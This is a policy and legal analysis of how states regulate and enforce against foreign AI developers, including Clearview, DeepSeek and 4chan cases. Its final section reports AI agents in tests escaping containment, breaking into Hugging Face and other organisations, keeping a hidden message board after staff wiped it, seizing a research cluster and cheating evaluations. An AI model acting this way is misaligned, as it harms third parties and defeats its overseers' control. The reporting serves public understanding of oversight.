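Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its Parliament has had trouble reaching foreign developers through other laws. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. Baroness Kidron, who proposed the offence, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika as examples of the problem. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, objected that the offence would apply only to companies based in the UK. All three chatbots come from American companies, so on his reading the offence would not have covered them.

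In October the UK government turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, it updates 2018 rules meant to protect services such as electricity, water and the National Health Service from cyber attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to the bill.

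The Bill already reaches outside companies through a power to designate critical suppliers. Narayan explained in a February committee debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), that regulators could use this power for suppliers whose failure would seriously disrupt society and the economy. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it could cover AI developers anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used an American model, or a product built on a model that anyone can download, the model's developer could become a critical supplier. Smith writes that the new clause would then let the government inspect the developer, test its models or make it test them, and impose sanctions if the developer refused.

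In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a much smaller power. Miller says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident in which someone has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, wants a stronger law, while Smith worries that regulation will slow Britain's access to new models, so each has a reason to stress a different danger.

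The government's stated purpose fits Miller's account better. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. But ministers plan to add further rules through secondary legislation after consulting the industry, so the power could grow towards what Smith fears. Ministers seem unsure how far it extends. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

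The choice of link would matter in a real incident. A California developer whose model helps to run a British power station is clearly connected to an essential service. If its model instead escaped from a test and attacked a British hospital that had never bought from the company, the developer would not be a supplier. Britain would then need the power over incidents, and that power would have to cover a company with no British customers.

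The House of Lords added the clause to the Bill, and MPs debated it in late November. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported on 30 November that the government still planned to pass the Bill, and on 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming. The government also proposed limits on which foreign authorities could receive information under the Bill.

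### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is closer to a pure effects test than anything in the EU's Act. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets a size threshold, such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The law treats a representative's breach of its duties as the company's own. The penalty for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which is less than many companies would pay a law firm to act as one. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

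China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop models without offering them to the public there, so they would not cover a model that an American company uses only internally. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the national internet regulator can tell other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. China has less need to require a representative or impose a large fine because it controls the connection between foreign services and Chinese users.

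| Law | What links a foreign developer to the country | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Placing a model on the EU market | Demand documents, test the model, fine the developer, remove the model from the market |
| UK Bill, as proposed | Supplying an essential service, or an incident with an AI agent | Gather information; possibly inspect and require tests |
| South Korea's Basic Act | Effects on Korean users or the Korean market | Order corrections and impose small fines |
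| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Have the service blocked |

### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can withhold its models from that country. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's Business Secretary, gave this as a reason not to force AI companies to accept independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said companies develop the most advanced models in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. He argued that a country with rules but "no one to regulate" would be as badly off as one with all the developers and no rules.

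Some MPs disagree, including Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, who wants a dedicated AI safety law. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had also suggested the day before that developers must allow independent testing. The government's own AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it said it was highly uncertain.

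The best evidence on lost access comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers compared European and US dates for 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, or about 41 and 26 models. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

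This partly supports Reynolds, but the details are less favourable to him. Data protection law appeared to be the main regulatory cause, especially where companies had trained on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Britain had no AI Act and still missed 7 per cent of releases, so avoiding a new AI law did not guarantee access.

The delays also rarely affected the most capable models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, though European software developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. Meta accounted for an unusually large share of the delayed or withheld releases, with about 26 per cent of its releases affected in the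 EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

Companies that give public reasons for a delay may blame regulators rather than admit that a product was not ready, so the study's figure of 56 could be too high. The figures also count a minor model the same as a major one, and leave out xAI and every Chinese developer. But the dataset ends in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's model rules, so it cannot show how companies will behave now that they face fines. It also contains no example of the law Reynolds was asked about, because neither market required developers to let outsiders test a model before release.

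John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. This advice is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to Britain than to the EU, because a developer would lose a market of about 70 million people by leaving Britain and about 450 million by leaving the EU. Kenya would have less bargaining power than either.

Reynolds's claim that Britain has no one to regulate is harder to accept, because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. The other large developers sell to British customers, and a country's regulator can attach conditions to sales there. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. On Smith's reading, Reynolds's government is seeking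 power to require the tests that Reynolds said could make Britain lose access.

A country that is friendly to developers can still lose access to their models. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of US export controls, not European rules. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation.

Reynolds is right that a British law could not stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement to address this when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would require developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the idea, saying that "no company or country can do this alone", according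 to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). If enough countries adopted the same rules, a developer would gain little by avoiding any one of them. But the United States, where most developers are, would need to join, and President Trump has warned against slowing AI down.

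## Can a regulator make a foreign AI company pay or obey?

If the EU fines an AI developer that keeps money in Frankfurt, German officials can seize that money. If everything the developer owns is in California, the EU would need an American court to collect the fine, and courts rarely do that for a foreign government.

### Foreign fines and foreign taxes

Chief Justice Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The U.S. Supreme Court decided what counts as penal in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). Attrill, a director of a New York company, had signed a certificate falsely stating that the shareholders had paid for all their stock. New York law therefore made him personally liable for the company's debts. Huntington, who had lent the company money, won a judgment of about $100,000 and tried to collect it in Maryland.

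Maryland's highest court refused because it considered the New York law penal, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Its test was whether the law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to someone who had been wronged, and Huntington was only recovering a debt. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Canada, used much the same test and let him collect in Ontario.

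The House of Lords applied a similar rule to taxes in *Government of India v. Taylor* (1955). A British company had run Delhi's electricity supply and trams, sold the business to the Indian government and gone into liquidation in England. India claimed unpaid tax from the company's remaining money. The judges rejected the claim, and Lord Keith reasoned that collecting tax is an act of sovereign power, which one country may not exercise inside another. Lawyers often extend this reasoning to other kinds of public law, including regulation.

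Suppose that, in the invented case, a Kenyan court orders the Ohio company to repay the woman's savings and a Kenyan regulator fines it. An Ohio court could enforce the repayment order if the Kenyan court had jurisdiction over the company and treated it fairly, but it would probably not enforce the fine. Most US states have adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that excludes taxes, fines and penalties. The woman may therefore find it easier to collect than the regulator would, though she would have to pay for lawsuits in two countries.

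Even if no foreign court will enforce a fine, it is still a valid debt in the country that imposed it. If the company later opens an office there, officials can collect it.

### Clearview AI in Britain

Clearview AI, a Delaware company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells police forces and security agencies the ability to search them. According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it had more than 20 billion images by October 2022 and was adding an estimated 75 million a day. When an officer uploads a picture of a suspect, the software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the stored faces, and returns up to 120 similar images with links to the pages they came from. The results may reveal where someone works, who their friends are or whether the police have arrested them.

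British clients tried Clearview's service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. Clearview had no British customers after that, but its database still contained the faces of people living in Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had. The ICO had investigated jointly with its Australian counterpart, as Castro-Edwards notes in *Clearview AI Inc wins appeal against £7.5m Information Commissioner’s Office fine*.

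Britain's data protection law, inherited from the EU, covers a foreign company if its handling of personal data is "related to" monitoring how people in Britain behave. But the law excludes activities that fell outside the scope of EU law. Clearview appealed, arguing that it did not monitor anyone and served only foreign law enforcement and security bodies.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, accepted most of the ICO's case on monitoring. It reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so behaviour includes what someone is doing or wearing in a photograph but not their height or name. A police force that uses search results to work out where a suspect will be is monitoring that person, even if it searches only once. The tribunal did not think Clearview itself monitored anyone, because sorting faces by similarity is a mathematical exercise that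 reveals nothing about what people do. But Clearview's clients could not have monitored people in this way without its database, so the tribunal found its work closely enough related to their monitoring.

Clearview still won its appeal in October 2023, because its clients did police and security work for foreign governments. The tribunal held that such work lay outside EU law, since one government may not control the activities of another, and it treated Clearview's processing as part of that work. The ICO said it could still act against other foreign companies because the ruling covered only "a specific exemption around foreign law enforcement", as Privacy Laws & Business' *Clearview wins its appeal against the ICO at the First Tier Tribunal* reported.

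Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. They read the exclusion as dividing responsibility between the EU and its member states. On that reading, it protected matters such as France's control of its own national security and had nothing to do with governments outside the EU. Those governments have their own immunity under international law, but Clearview did not claim to be part of a government or to act as the agent of one. Its barrister, Anya Proops, argued instead that each search merged the company's work with its client's, so that they were "two sides of the same coin". The judges saw an ordinary transaction in which the client uploads a picture and Clearview looks for a match.

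The Upper Tribunal also interpreted monitoring more broadly, holding that a company can monitor people just by collecting and sorting data for possible later use. A hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby monitors its guests even if nobody watches the recording. The judges were not persuaded by the argument that Clearview sorts faces rather than behaviour, because anyone who wanted to monitor people would file the information by identity.

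Proops also relied on Britain's version of the presumption against extraterritoriality, which rests partly on the futility of making laws for foreigners abroad. The judges replied that this statute expressly covers companies abroad. They were right about jurisdiction to prescribe, but the futility argument has some merit when applied to enforcement.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. In December it gave Clearview permission to appeal before that decision was made, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

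Clearview told the court that the law covers only companies that monitor people themselves, and that Clearview does not. The ICO pointed to promotional material in which the company offered "intelligence about human activities and behavioral trends", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview's lawyer said that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the rest also worked in law enforcement or national security. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case, argues that if the judges decide Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal would fail whoever the clients are, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

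The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet. If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to consider the fine itself, more than four years after the ICO imposed it. The ICO would then have to collect from a company with no known assets in Britain. Clearview says the deletion order would put it out of business. The ICO could do little to enforce that order, but Clearview sells to governments, and some of them might not want a supplier that openly defies a British court.

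### Other countries' rulings against Clearview

Clearview fought the British fine but has mostly ignored the European ones.

| Authority | Decision | Penalty | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None known |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | None; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None known |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | None known |
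| Austria | May 2023 | Deletion order, no fine | Not applicable |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for not complying | None known |

The fines from the four EU countries total almost €96 million, not counting any Dutch penalty for noncompliance. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview's chief lawyer called the decision unenforceable and said the company had no customers or place of business in the EU.

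In December 2021, the privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of their provinces' residents without consent and to delete those it had. The orders carried no fines. Clearview had stopped serving Canadian customers in 2020 and argued that provincial law did not cover it. A British Columbia judge disagreed in December 2024, finding a real and substantial connection between the company and the province. In May 2025 an Alberta judge also held that his province's law applied, but he struck down part of the law's definition of publicly available information because it restricted freedom of expression too much. In October 2025 Clearview was before an appeals court in Canada, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

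Illinois got further because American courts can enforce their orders against Clearview, an American company. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit there. It then blocked searches of photographs located in Illinois and stopped creating face data from images whose location data, server or web address pointed to the state. The filter was crude, since only about 2 per cent of Clearview's images carried data on where they were taken, but Clearview could have built the same one for Britain or France.

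Even in the United States, where Clearview AI is based, people whose photographs it collected have struggled to get compensation. A federal appeals court threw out a separate nationwide settlement, partly because it offered some of them only "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy had more success with a company that wanted Italian users. On 28 January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming one of the most downloaded apps in the world, the Italian data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

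The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Italian authority ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, but it did not fine them. Even after the order, Italians could at first still use the chatbot's website, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could download the model and run it without DeepSeek's involvement.

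Even so, DeepSeek did not maintain its claim that it was outside Italy's jurisdiction. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case, alleging that the company did not clearly warn users that the chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

South Korea got a quicker result. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the data protection regulator's request, and downloads resumed in April after it revised its privacy policy. Neither country needed a Chinese court, because DeepSeek wanted to be available in both. Clearview, by contrast, had already stopped selling in Europe and could keep collecting images of Europeans' faces from America.

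### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

4chan, an American message board, wants British visitors but refuses to follow British rules. A small AI developer with British users and no British assets would be in much the same position. 4chan had over 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that more than 7 per cent of its users were British, or about 1.4 million people. It also says it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

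In April 2025 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, demanded a copy of 4chan's assessment of the risk from illegal content. 4chan did not provide one, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography. At the rates and time limits in Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), daily penalties could add as much as £54,000. City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* reported that 4chan responded with mockery and gave no sign that it would pay.

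In August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already asked a court in Washington, D.C., to declare that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). Kiwi Farms had first blocked British visitors to stay outside the Act but later let them back in, according to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025).

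Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom was close enough to the British government to share its immunity from being sued in American courts. He did not decide whether the fines violated the forums' rights. He wrote that the forums lost because they tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

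Contreras also said that Ofcom would probably have to collect its fines in the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited a British libel judgment that a Washington court rejected in 1995. Even if the fines were constitutional, he added, American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes these passages as proof that Ofcom has lost. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remarks were not needed for the ruling, so they do not bind other judges. But they are consistent with *Huntington*, and Ofcom would take a large risk by testing them.

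Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts prevented enforcement, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not collect its fines. Companies had paid only two of the eleven fines it had issued under the Online Safety Act. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were operating as before, according to a political blog quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*.

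Ofcom is more effective than its unpaid fines suggest. When a pornography site blocks Britain, most British children can no longer see it, which was the purpose of the age checks. Ofcom says nearly 80 per cent of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain now have such checks. Byrne himself writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He may not know about every company that ignored an order, but the figure suggests that most companies obey a foreign regulator without being forced. The cost of pursuing the rest is harder to judge because Ofcom (2026) has refused to say how much it spent on the American lawsuit.

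### American measures against foreign regulators

Some members of Congress want to let companies like 4chan bring the kind of lawsuit that Contreras blocked. According to Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, that bill and the HOMEFRONT Act would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. If 4chan won damages under such a law, British courts might be as unwilling to help it collect as American courts would be to help Ofcom, but a regulator could lose any money it held in the United States.

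Congress passed a narrower law of this kind in 2010, the SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless it meets American standards of free speech. The State Department has also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 it denied visas to five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, whom it accused of trying to censor American platforms.

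An AI developer could probably use the new bills against an order about what its chatbot may tell users. A fine for hiding a serious incident would be harder to describe as censorship, though a developer might argue, as xAI has in California, that a duty to disclose information is compelled speech.

### Pressure without a foreign court

Regulators can enforce their decisions more easily against the largest AI companies than against 4chan, because those companies have offices in Europe and customers there who owe them money. Ofcom announced its investigation of X amid public concern about the Grok chatbot, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*. X has staff and advertisers in Britain. A regulator has to use other means against a company that has neither.

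| Means of pressure | Cost to users | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by internet providers | They lose the whole service, including its harmless uses | Users get round the block, or the company does not need local visitors |
| App stores and payment firms | New users cannot install the app or pay | The service is free and works in a browser, or people can download the model |
| Penalties on local customers | They lose a tool they may depend on | All the customers are abroad |
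| Authorised representatives | Almost none | The company appoints nobody, or the representative is not liable for its fines |
| Personal liability | Almost none | The executives stay away |
| Exclusion from the market | They lose the product, possibly for good | The company does not sell there or is willing to leave |

Ofcom can ask a British court to make internet providers block a site. Many users won't bother to get around such a block, though Byrne says they will easily do so with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around blocks rose. Although people were getting around the ban, OpenAI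 made changes to satisfy the authority and restored the service within about a month.

Similarly, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without consent, and both lifted their blocks within weeks after X promised better safeguards. Blocking Clearview's website would not protect Britons, because they do not visit it and Clearview's software collects their photographs from other websites. Those websites can post instructions for such software to stay out, but the First-tier Tribunal found that some of the programs Clearview used did not follow them.

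Regulators can easily put pressure on app stores because Apple and Google have a lot to lose in almost every country. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content, which required them to consider removing it. Payment firms are also cautious about breaking the law, and Ofcom can seek court orders against them and against advertising companies. But a free chatbot with rich investors could operate for years without payment services or advertising. App stores also have no control over models that people have already downloaded.

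In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority used its power over a local customer, fining the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview. The Dutch authority has also warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy fines for using the service. Such penalties help keep Clearview out of Europe, but they don't stop American police from using it to search for European faces. Kenya would have even less leverage in the invented case, because the only customer is in Ohio.

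In 2022, Italy ordered Clearview to appoint a data protection representative. Obeying such an order does little for a company's victims, since an English court held in 2021 that people could not sue a foreign company's representative for the company's own breaches. Regulators could ask for more, such as a deposit that the company would forfeit if it did not pay a fine. A company that intends to ignore the regulator would refuse to pay the deposit too, but its refusal would give the regulator an early reason to keep the company out of the market.

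Personal liability is more frightening than a penalty against the company. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris in August 2024, and within weeks the company said it would give authorities more information about users suspected of crimes. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison if prosecutors take up the case and the managers travel to Europe. If they stay in America, Austria would have to ask for extradition, which normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Users lose nothing directly when executives are prosecuted, but an executive may be punished for someone else's decision, and a government that dislikes a chatbot's answers about it could use the same threat.

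Exclusion from the market is probably the strongest threat against a large AI developer. A company with millions of European subscribers would lose far more if the EU's AI Office removed its model than from most fines. Exclusion also hurts users the most, since hospitals and businesses may have built systems on the model. And a regulator can use it only once. Ofcom has little left to threaten the four sites with now that they have blocked Britain, unless they want to come back.

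## Who can act when an AI system causes harm in another country?

Ofcom knew which company it was fining when 4chan refused to pay, but Hugging Face took about a week to learn whose AI agent had broken into its systems in July 2026. The agent was OpenAI's. Over the next two months, the public learned of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta and of an earlier one on a German website. The known losses were small, but regulators in several places had to work out whether they could demand an explanation.

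### What happened and who was told

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI said it was contacting the owners.

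OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. In late May, an internal team noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, but the staff who dealt with a related fault in early July did not grasp what this meant. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and took some private data and company credentials. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The next day, its staff connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

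Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. It went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more cases, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misconfigured test environment had left its Claude models connected to the internet, and they had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

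In the German case, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a collaborative website for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | German website |
|---|---|---|---|
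| When it happened | July | Earliest in April | May to July |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | 24 July | Date not public |
| Victim told | 21 July | 27 July; one not yet reached on 30 July | Not public |
| European Commission told | Before OpenAI went public | Before Anthropic went public | By 7 September; exact date withheld |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 5 September |

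OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, but OpenAI's August account mentions servers in four regions without naming them. Anthropic has not named the three organisations or their countries. The German website is therefore the clearest example of a developer in one country and a victim in another.

### California

California had the most power over both developers, because their staff and records are there. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The definition does not depend on where the victim is, so an attack on a company in Munich could count.

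Whether a developer must report an AI security incident depends heavily on how much harm the incident caused. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The thresholds range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

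Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's models might have met the first two of those conditions. The models had evaded restrictions, though it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met the last condition, because it injured nobody and cost little. But they were writing in July, before OpenAI disclosed in August that its agents had rebuilt a hidden message board after staff wiped it, and had later taken full control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. It would now be awkward for the company to argue that the incident had not shown a greater risk of catastrophe.

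The state nevertheless said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either. California lacked power because of the subject, not the border, much as Pennsylvania's commission lacked power over Robert Goeke's internet bill.

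Lawmakers chose that limit, narrowing some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, says Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed his broader 2024 bill. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". New York and Illinois copied the definition into their laws, so they will have the same problem.

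An incident report under SB 53 gives officials little information. The developer has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. California can share the report with its legislature, governor and other state agencies, and with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Foreign regulators are not on that list, so if an incident harmed people in Germany, California could know about it but have no express power under SB 53 to tell the German authorities.

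### The EU's AI Office

The EU imposed a broader reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code that OpenAI signed sets specific deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

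Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could still only deal with developers informally when the Hugging Face break-in came to light. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had nevertheless notified it (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

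The German case went less smoothly. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company delayed. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they disclosed it. A report filed weeks after they found out would have missed the five-day limit, if that limit applied. But the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, and The Next Web notes that neither deadline clearly covers such a case. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

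By October the AI Office had moved beyond informal contact. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission considered the information they had volunteered insufficient and asked for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It was not public whether it had asked by simple request or formal decision, and the Commission had not found any breach of the Act.

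The companies could argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks a real system. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt the Act applies. A Commission official thinks it can if an escape affects the EU market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

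The official's argument resembles the effects doctrine, but the Act's model rules depend on whether a model is placed on the market, not on its effects. The Commission would do better to concentrate on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Sol's agents played a smaller part in the break-in, but they copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. The Commission's case is much weaker for the unreleased research model that did most of the rest.

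### Data protection authorities

European data protection law requires an organisation to tell its national authority about a breach that puts personal data at risk, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The duty falls on the organisation that held the data, so it applies wherever the attacker is. This makes it useful when a foreign AI agent breaks in, but only if the organisation notices.

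Hugging Face informed data protection authorities after an earlier breach, as Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*. In its statement of 16 July 2026, the company mentioned only law enforcement, but it was still checking then whether the attack had affected customers' data. Anthropic has not said whether the rows in the database its models reached were about people. The organisations it contacted on 27 July could hardly have reported a breach before then, because they did not know about it. In the April case, the authority would have had to wait three months for a company in California to contact the affected organisation.

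### Britain and the US federal government

Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models* concludes that Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, would not apply, because the offence requires a "person" to gain unauthorised access and English law does not treat an AI model as a person. The article calls the question hypothetical, since the Hugging Face break-in did not happen in the UK.

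Prosecutors could still look at the people who ran the test. Their main difficulty would be proving intent, since OpenAI's staff had meant to keep the models contained. Distance would matter less, because the Act covers access to a computer in Britain even if the hacker is abroad. The AI Security Institute studies this kind of behaviour but does not police it. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that all the frontier models the institute had recently tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Britain therefore had expertise but no clear power to demand an explanation from OpenAI. The amendment it proposed in October might provide that power.

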